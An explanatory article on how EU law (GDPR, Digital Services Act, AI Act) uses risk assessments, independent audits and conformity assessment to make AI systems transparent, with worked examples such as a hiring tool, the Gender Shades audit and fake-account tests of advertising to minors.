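# Risk assessments and independent audits as transparency mechanisms in European Union AI regulation

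## What does it mean to make an AI system transparent by assessing it?

Risk assessments and independent audits are two of the main ways European Union law lets outsiders learn what an AI system does. The law requires someone with access to the system, usually the company itself and sometimes an outside firm, to examine it and write down the result. Regulators, customers and, to a lesser degree, the public then rely on that document. The law rarely requires a company to publish its code, data or model. Most of the assessment and audit duties come from three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act.

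### Why publishing the code would tell an outsider little

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a reader can trace a decision back to a line of code. For most modern AI systems, developers instead set up a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure tunes them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of parameters. Together they determine how the model behaves, but no single parameter represents a rule such as "mark down applicants with a gap in employment". Some developers publish their models' parameters, but outsiders still have to test those models to learn how they behave.

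Suppose a bank buys a tool from a software developer to sort job applications, and the tool ranks one applicant near the bottom. The applicant cannot tell whether the cause was a career break, a foreign surname or simply a weak application, and the bank may not know either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a claim for public benefits. A copy of the tool's parameters would not help the applicant much. It might help to run the tool on thousands of matched applications that differ only in the surname, or to examine the training data or the developer's own test records, but these checks require skill, time and access.

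Companies also have reasons to keep the material secret. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has copied the product. Spammers who know how a ranking system works can manipulate its results, and training data may contain personal information. Some of these reasons are better than others, and a company whose system works badly has the same interest in secrecy.

### Relying on someone else's examination

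Assessment is a way around both obstacles. One party examines the system confidentially, and everyone else reads the conclusion. The value of that conclusion depends heavily on what the examiner was allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders might check the companies that build the most advanced models, found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It argued that meaningful assurance requires independent access to what companies do not publish.

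The terms for these examinations overlap in everyday use but refer to different exercises. An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion. An examination without criteria may still be useful research, but it cannot result in a pass or fail.

A *risk assessment* identifies in advance what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how bad it would be. This follows the AI Act's definition of risk, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The company usually decides what risk is acceptable, at least at first. An *impact assessment* is an organisation's written analysis of how a planned use of a system could affect people's rights. Because it starts from the use and the people affected, the same software can need a fresh analysis in each new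 setting.

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. It comes from product safety law, where it applies to goods such as lifts and medical devices. Unlike a risk assessment, it results in a pass or a fail, and a product that fails may not enter the market.

Who checks an AI system matters as much as the type of check. In a first-party audit, the developer's own staff test the hiring tool. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a stake in the outcome, such as a bank that wants to buy the tool or a consultancy that the developer hires. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent outsider, such as a university team or a public authority. These categories can overlap in practice, because a consultancy may follow strict independence rules and still be paid by the company it audits.

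### The three laws

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. It covers many AI systems because they are trained on personal data or use it to evaluate people. If a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that this threshold is a tenth of the EU's population. There are now 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

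The DSA is a law on platforms, but it matters for AI for two reasons. First, platforms' feeds run on recommender systems, software that picks the posts, videos or products each user sees, generally by learning from users' behaviour. The DSA makes the companies examine how the design of this software contributes to harm. Second, on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that a chatbot with web access fits the definition. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the new duties cover the search function, and many people use ChatGPT without it.

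The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it, and the *deployer*, who uses it at work. In the hiring example, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's full requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and systems that form part of the regulated products listed in Annex I. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The European Commission explains in its published answers to questions about the Act that a model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Providers of such models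 must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find.

The same AI system can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act. When the system is part of a very large service, the DSA's risk assessment and audit are the "first point of entry", according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's AI Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

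### Transparent to whom?

An AI system can be transparent to regulators without being transparent to anyone else. Under the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union, a very large service must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if the Commission or its national regulator asks. It must also give them the data they need to check compliance. The officials must protect trade secrets, so most of what they learn stays confidential.

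A person affected by a decision wants an explanation of their own case. Under the AI Act, a deployer must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. It must also give a clear and meaningful explanation on request where the decision has legal effects. The GDPR gives people a related right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. From such an explanation, a rejected applicant may learn that her career break counted against her, but not whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

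Transparency to the public is the most limited of the three kinds and takes the form of registers, summaries and published reports. The DSA, for instance, lets a service remove passages from its public reports if they are confidential or would expose serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The service must still give the authorities the full version, with reasons for each removal. Researchers can make more information public. If a national regulator approves their project, they may obtain internal data from a very large service to study systemic risks, and they must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

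The last two columns of the table show how unevenly the main instruments serve these audiences.

| Instrument | Who assesses | When | Against what | Who receives the result | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Before a use of personal data that is likely to be high-risk | Necessity of the use; risks to people's rights and freedoms | The organisation itself; the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Nothing compulsory |
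| Systemic-risk assessment (DSA) | The very large service | At least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Illegal content and harms to rights, elections, public security, health and minors | The Commission and the national regulator | A report of the results, minus confidential parts |
| Independent audit (DSA) | An outside organisation, at the service's expense | At least yearly | The service's DSA duties and its commitments under codes of conduct | The service, then the Commission and the national regulator | The audit report and the service's response, minus confidential parts |
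| Conformity assessment (AI Act) | The provider; for some systems a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy | Authorities, on request | For most Annex III systems, an entry in an EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act) | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use | Effects on fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | For most public bodies, a summary in the EU database |
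| Evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk (AI Act) | The provider, sometimes with outside evaluators | Throughout the model's life | Systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control | The AI Office | A summary of the training content; the Act does not require publication of the evaluation |

Of these assessments, only the DSA audit always involves an outsider, and under the European Union's detailed rules for those audits, the audited service contracts the organisation that audits it. Among the Annex III uses, notified bodies have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the developer of the bank's hiring tool would assess the tool itself before putting it on the market.

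### What applies now and what comes later

The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start. It delayed those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve. As of December 2026, the duties are as follows.

Already in application:

- May 2018: the GDPR, with its data protection impact assessments.
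- Late August 2023: risk assessment and audit duties for the first very large services, which the Commission had designated that April. The rest of the DSA followed on 17 February 2024.
- 2 February 2025: the AI Act's first bans on particular practices.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining AI Act, apart from the high-risk rules.

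Still to come:

- January 2027: DSA duties for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III, and with them conformity assessment and the fundamental rights impact assessment.
- 2 August 2028: the same requirements and conformity assessment for high-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical software.

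The amending law attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The standards matter because a system that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, is presumed to meet the requirement that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one such standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still under development.

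The postponement covers only the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment procedures and on the right to an explanation are outside those sections. On a plain reading, both have applied since August 2026, but they have little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

Some high-risk systems will also remain exempt after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without a conformity assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years without an assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

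## How does one audit an algorithm?

Social scientists sent matched job applications to human employers long before anyone thought to test software such as the bank's hiring tool that way. For accountants, an audit means checking that a company has the right procedures and that its staff follow them. Software companies have developed ways to audit their own products before release. The EU's rules on assessment and audit draw on all three traditions, and the choice of method can change an audit's result.

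### Testing from the outside

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers write two equally good CVs, put a name such as Emily on one and a name such as Lakisha on the other, and send them to real employers. They randomly choose which employer gets which name. If Emily gets more replies, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else differs systematically.

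In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed something similar for online platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and American set the sorting rules to favour its own flights. The company's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 US regulators made the company disclose its sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

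Travel agents noticed what American was doing, but users of online platforms often cannot tell when a platform favors its own services. Someone who looks up a symptom may be just as happy with a search engine's own health page as with a rival's. Platforms also show different people different results, so one person's searches reveal little. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that an audit needs many systematic tests, and they described five designs.

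In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. This can expose an explicit rule, such as an instruction to list the system owner's flights first, but works badly when a system's behaviour depends on the data it receives. The discussion site Reddit published its ranking code except for one component, which it kept secret to hinder spammers. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of the published code did.

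Researchers can survey users without interfering with the platform, by asking them what they saw or asking them to share their searches and results. A survey can show what real users receive, but not why. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause might be their income, their location or the words they type. People also misremember, and many will not share their medical or financial searches. Software that automatically saves the screen removes the need to rely on memory, but the privacy problem remains.

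Scraping means sending a platform many automated requests and saving the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count the 76,897 film categories behind Netflix's recommendations. The method suits information that anyone can see. Researchers learn little from it about how the platform treats different users, because a scraping script does not behave like a user.

Researchers who use "sock puppets" create software-run fake accounts that differ in a chosen characteristic. This method comes closest to the CV experiment, since the researchers decide what varies and can identify causes. Fake accounts can also be given characteristics that volunteers may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. But the researchers deceive the platform and feed it false data. Platforms' terms of use generally forbid this, and it could be a crime under US law as of 2014.

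Crowdsourcing gives the same tasks to paid or volunteer human testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought this was the most promising design, largely because a person using a website is unlikely to break rules against bots. Crowdsourcing costs more, however, and testers who pretend to be someone else still feed the platform false data.

Each of the five designs examines a single company, such as one that runs a search engine, whereas the housing studies estimate how common discrimination is among landlords in general. Sandvig and colleagues expected companies to resist such audits.

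### Gender Shades and the companies' response

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was the first audit of commercial face-analysis software for differences by both gender and skin type. It tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face "male" or "female". The researchers had no access to code or training data, so they submitted photographs as a customer would and counted the mistakes.

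Suitable photographs were hard to find. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing test collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first. A company whose system misclassified all of these women, and no one else, could still report an accuracy above 95%.

They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. The services had the following error rates.

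| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures hide the problem. IBM's service was wrong about one face in eight overall, but about one darker-skinned woman in three.

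Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone to check whether poor photographs explained the gap. These portraits varied less in pose and lighting than those from Rwanda and Senegal, and they included many people of both lighter and darker skin. The gap remained, with Microsoft's service misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The audit could not establish the cause, but the researchers suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which they could not inspect.

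In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, had not been part of the first audit, and their error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that naming companies leads them to reduce these errors, but Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too, since nobody had tested them in 2017.

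The companies' own figures also needed checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The auditors measured an error rate of 16.97%.

### Auditing from the inside

Buolamwini and Gebru tested products already on sale. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch, when the company can still change or abandon the product. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where manufacturers document their design decisions so that an inspector can retrace them. They warned that the work would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

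The audit has five stages. The table shows how each applies to one of the researchers' invented cases, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce or collect | In the photo booth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the product's purpose and look at similar products | An ethical review and a social impact assessment | The likely harm is inconvenience or exclusion |
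| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin a list of ways the product could fail | A map of the people involved and notes from the interviews | The booth may fail autistic people, or people from cultures with other norms about smiling |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development team's records and note what is missing | A checklist, plus descriptions of the model and its training data | 77.8% of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger |
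| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart of how likely and how severe each failure is | The detector works less well for some under-represented groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's ethical principles | A plan to reduce the risks, a file of all the records and a summary report | Retrain on more varied photographs and let customers opt in |

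The other hypothetical case is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child to be injured or killed. After the same five stages, the company might delay or cancel the project.

Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a product that outsiders rarely see. But they work for the company, and Raji and colleagues acknowledged that such an audit could turn into reputation management. The auditors also measure the product against the company's own principles, which may be vague, and Raji and colleagues left open how large a difference in error rates between groups a company should accept. Until someone sets that threshold, auditors can produce a list of concerns and a plan, but not a clear pass or fail.

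### When the system has no single purpose

Unlike a photo booth, which does one thing, a large language model can draft emails, summarise medical notes or rank job applicants, and its developer does not know in advance which of these its customers will choose. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed dealing with this by dividing the audit into three layers. Suppose the developer of the bank's hiring tool built it on another company's language model.

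A governance audit would examine how the company that made the model manages quality, who is responsible for failures, and what records the company keeps of its training data, design choices and tests. The auditors would need access to staff, documents and data, under a confidentiality agreement.

A model audit would test the language model before anyone builds on it. The auditors would measure at least how well it performs a range of tasks, how it handles unusual or hostile inputs, how easily someone could extract personal data from it and how often it produces falsehoods. An application audit would then examine whether the hiring tool's purpose is lawful and how the tool affects applicants over time.

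Somebody has to check the model before it is built into an application, even if it harms nobody until then, because the hiring tool's developer cannot repair some faults, such as gaps in the model's training data. A good result is harder to define for a model without a fixed use. TruthfulQA, one of the tests that the proposal recommends, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including healthcare and politics. A model can score well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field, so the bank would learn little from the score about the model's reliability in hiring.

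Some systems keep learning after release, and users may discover abilities in a model that nobody tested. *Auditing large language models* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of applications as well as checks before launch. The AI Act similarly distinguishes between models and applications.

### Auditing as accountants do it

The firms that audit very large services under the DSA brought their methods from accounting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) reports that the first DSA audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. In assurance work, an independent professional gathers evidence about a company's claim and states a conclusion that others can rely on.

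Solarova and colleagues list five techniques that auditors use under the standard. Suppose a platform claims that its moderators review every report of illegal content within a day.

- Inspection: the auditor reads the written policy and checks the time stamps on a sample of past reports.
- Observation: the auditor watches moderators at work.
- Inquiry: the auditor asks managers how the process runs, and what happens at weekends.
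- Confirmation: the auditor asks people outside the company, such as those who filed the reports, when they got an answer.
- Re-performance: the auditor takes some reports through the procedure independently and compares the results.

Together these give good evidence about the one-day deadline, because the rule is the same for every report and a process that works in March will probably work in April unless somebody changes it. Many financial controls are similar, such as a rule that two managers must approve each large payment, and auditors developed their techniques for such controls.

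A recommender system shows different posts to different people, and it changes as it learns from their behaviour and as engineers modify it. The DSA requires very large services to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. An auditor can confirm that the menu includes this option, inspect the settings behind it and interview the engineers. These checks do not show whether the feed of a user with two years of history changes when she selects the option. Solarova and colleagues found that some of the first audits checked only that the option was there.

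Repeating the check every month would deal with changes over time. The auditor also has to test the system with many different accounts to learn how it treats different people. The company's own explanations are a poor substitute for these tests. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gave users for its recommendations. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

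Behavioural audits, which study a system's outputs without relying on its maker's documents, have a narrower reach. An auditor cannot learn from fake accounts whether the company trains its moderators well or who is responsible for managing risk. Solarova and colleagues therefore recommend using behavioural tests alongside the accountants' methods. The EU's detailed audit rules allow this. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that the rules define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems".

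### A worked example: advertising to minors

The DSA forbids platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Solarova and colleagues outline how an auditor could use fake accounts to test whether platforms comply.

The auditor starts by creating two groups of accounts, one with stated ages from 14 to 17 and the other with stated ages from 18 to 25. Age should be the only difference between the groups, so the auditor spreads gender, country and interests such as beauty, gaming and fitness evenly across both.

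Each account then needs a history for the platform to learn from, so software searches for videos on the account's topic and plays them. The software then uses the platform through each account for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days, and records the advertisements that appear.

The auditor counts how many of these advertisements match the account's interest. For a gaming account, a gaming advertisement counts as personalised, while a shampoo advertisement does not. Finally, the auditor compares the two groups. Solarova and colleagues propose that if the minors' figure is not lower than the adults' by a statistically significant margin, one that chance would not easily explain, the auditor can conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

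Finding no significant difference between the advertisements shown to adults and to minors does not prove that a platform profiles minors. With too few accounts, even a large real difference may fail to reach significance, and the auditor would then accuse a platform that obeys the law. A significant difference does not prove compliance either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the advertisements shown to adults match their interests, and 25% of those shown to minors do. With enough accounts, that difference is significant and the platform passes. But if only 10% would match without any profiling, the platform is still profiling minors, though less than it profiles adults.

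A better test would compare minors with other minors. If 15-year-olds with a gaming history see more gaming advertisements than 15-year-olds with a fitness history, the platform is probably using their histories. All the accounts would have to watch the same videos while the auditor counts the advertisements, because a platform can place a gaming advertisement next to a gaming video without using any information about the viewer. The adult accounts would still be useful for checking the method. If the platform profiles adults and the test doesn't detect it, the test is too weak to clear the platform of profiling minors.

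Even a well-designed version covers only minors who give their real age, so it would not show what happens to a 14-year-old who signs up as a 20-year-old.

### The methods in use, and whether systems are ready for them

Researchers still run most fake-account audits, though some campaign groups and journalists use them too. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated TikTok's recommendations this way in 2021. Solarova and colleagues describe several obstacles to wider use. Auditors have to write separate software for each platform and adapt it to each new question. Researchers script the accounts' behaviour by hand, which makes it more predictable than that of real people. Platforms also change often, and other researchers have had trouble replicating published audits.

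Sekwenz and colleagues propose a method similar to an accountant's spot check. The auditor draws a sample of posts and judges each one against the law and the platform's own terms. A random sample lets the auditor estimate how common illegal posts are. Researchers often select posts by hashtag instead, which is easier but misses any post without the hashtag. The EU's audit rules require auditors to justify the size of their sample and how they chose it.

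The result also depends on when the auditor draws the sample. A sample taken before moderation shows what people try to publish, while one taken afterward shows what users see and how much the moderators and filters missed. Outside researchers usually have only the posts that remain after moderation, so if they find little illegal content, they cannot tell whether the platform moderates well or its users rarely post such material.

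Sampling and most of the other methods also depend on what the company has recorded. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and distinguishes it from explainability. An auditor can assess a system whose individual decisions nobody can explain, as long as its developer has kept records of the training data, the tests and the system's activity. Many developers keep poor records, and the paper reports that they often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. Inaccurately labelled data from outside suppliers can add to the problem.

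Missing records could matter more than the model's complexity for the rejected applicant at the bank. Suppose the developer has updated the hiring tool since she applied and kept neither the old version nor a log of what it did. An auditor could then test the current tool thoroughly and still not find out why the old one ranked her near the bottom. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems under Annex III to keep technical documentation and build automatic logging into those systems.

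## How does a maker show that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act?

The documentation and logs that the AI Act will require from December 2027 serve as evidence in the conformity assessment. The developer of the bank's hiring tool will carry out that assessment itself. Makers of some biometric systems must use an outside organisation, as must makers of physical products whose own safety laws require one.

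### From lifts to software

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2008 framework behind much of EU product safety law, which gives lawmakers eight standard procedures to choose from when they regulate a product. In the lightest, the manufacturer checks its own product. In heavier ones, a notified body examines the product, the manufacturer's quality controls or both. Lawmakers are supposed to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards.

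Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the product complies with the law and attaches the CE mark, the two letters found on toys and phone chargers. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, not an official seal of approval.

Testing works well for a lift because an inspector can load it with weights and see whether the brakes hold, and engineers broadly agree on what counts as a failure. A hiring tool is harder to test because it may behave differently after an update or as it learns from recruiters' choices. If it treats some applicants unfairly, they may never find out, and people disagree about what a fair ranking would be.

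Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so the assessor also has to examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour and return while the system is in use. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which approves outside assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessments. But their point about one-off inspections applies equally when a company assesses itself.

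### What the provider has to show

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains these requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 9, risk management: identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and keep doing so throughout its life.
- Article 10, data: train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
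- Article 11, technical documentation: write down the evidence that the system complies before it goes on sale.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it can log events automatically.
- Article 13, instructions for use: tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and what could make it fail.
- Article 14, human oversight: enable the people in charge to understand, overrule and stop the system.
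- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it.

These articles set no figures for accuracy or fairness. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider must judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Providers must define their measures and thresholds before they test, so they can't choose a threshold to fit the results, but they can still choose a lenient one. Unless a technical standard sets a limit, the provider also decides how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable.

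Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. The provider describes the system's purpose, what it optimises for and the trade-offs behind its design. It explains where the training data came from and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned it. The documentation also contains signed and dated test reports, the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, the foreseeable unintended outcomes and a record of later changes.

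The provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on sale, but it only has to keep the logs under its control for six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. An applicant who complains after a year may therefore find that the record of her own ranking is gone, even though the provider still has the file on the hiring tool.

A developer that builds on another company's language model may not know where the model's training data came from. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. The July 2026 amendment introduced fines for breaching this duty.

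### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment, credit and policing, the procedure is internal control, which the provider carries out under Annex VI without any outsider taking part. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Internal control is mainly a review of documents, because the testing takes place earlier, under Article 9.

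The eighth area, biometrics, covers remote identification (such as finding a face in a crowd), emotion recognition, and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin. It does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications that the Commission may issue, it can choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use the notified body.

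AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in the product's safety law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements at the same time. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards for the product. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may do so only if it also follows standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

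This reliance on older laws leaves a gap, because AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, even when a malfunction could kill the patient. As a result, none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to an AI safety component in such a device, even those the manufacturer could check itself.

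### A tool that ranks job applicants

The developer of the bank's hiring tool first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. The list of high-risk systems in Annex III includes those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their work history is profiling, so the developer can't claim the exemption by arguing that a ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision.

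The developer then has to test the tool for bias. To find out whether the tool ranks people of one ethnic origin lower, the developer needs to know the ethnic origin of the people in the test data. Data protection law treats this information as especially sensitive. The Act allows the developer to use it under strict security if no other data would work, but the developer must delete it after correcting the bias.

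Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women. It passes if the developer decided before testing to accept a gap of up to ten percentage points, but if the limit was five, it fails and the developer must improve it. The developer must be able to justify the limit it chose, but no outsider reviews that choice before the sale. The bank could still break discrimination law by using a tool that passed.

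By the time the tool goes on sale, the developer has produced these documents:

| Document | What it contains | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management documentation | Procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, and who is responsible for each | The developer, against Article 17 |
| Risk management records | Risks, such as low rankings for people with career breaks, and what the developer did about them | The developer |
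| Technical documentation | Design choices, training data, test reports and accuracy for different groups | The developer, against Articles 9 to 15 |
| Instructions for use | The tool's purpose, accuracy and limits, and how recruiters can overrule it | The developer |
| Post-market monitoring plan | The data that the developer will collect from the bank and other customers | The developer, against the technical documentation |
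| EU declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the tool meets the Act | The developer signs it on its "sole responsibility" |
| Entry in the EU database | The tool's purpose, its basic logic and a copy of the declaration | The developer submits it |

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who checks that the developer has drawn up the declaration and the technical documentation and carried out the right procedure. A company that imports the tool makes similar checks. Neither has to judge whether the bias tests were adequate. A national authority can ask for the documents later.

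### A remote face-recognition system

Suppose another company makes a system that compares faces at a stadium entrance with photographs of banned fans, in a country that allows this. The system must meet the same requirements and a few more. It must log which database it searched and which faces it matched, and at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the stadium acts on it.

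A maker that cannot rely on harmonised standards or Commission specifications must apply to a notified body. The maker chooses the body and must declare that it has not filed the same application with another. The notified body then assesses the maker's quality management system and examines the technical documentation.

Unlike internal control, assessment by a notified body lets someone other than the maker test the maker's claims. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask the maker for more tests, and it must run its own if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. For example, it could check error rates for darker-skinned women, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but with access to the training data, which they lacked. It may examine the model's parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable way of checking the system.

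If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, and the body's identification number appears next to the CE mark. If the system fails because of its training data, the maker has to retrain it before applying again. A maker can't easily hide a refusal by applying to another notified body, because these bodies must inform each other of the certificates they refuse.

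The notified body also returns for periodic audits, visits the maker's premises and may test the system again. Annex VI, by contrast, requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, as Jacobs and colleagues note. The developer of the hiring tool has to keep its system compliant, but no outside body makes scheduled checks that it does.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the face-recognition system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

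### Changes and monitoring after sale

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

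Suppose the developer replaces the language model inside the hiring tool. It must assess the tool again if it had not planned for this change and the new model affects the tool's accuracy or bias. The developer decides for itself whether this is required, but the maker of the stadium system would have to report such a change to its notified body, which decides whether a new assessment is necessary. If the bank that uses the hiring tool adapts it to choose which employees to dismiss, the bank becomes the provider and must carry out its own conformity assessment.

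Every provider of a high-risk system also has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the tool unlawfully discriminated against women, the developer would have to report it. But a provider may not find discrimination unless its monitoring plan includes comparing results for different groups.

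### Missing standards and notified bodies

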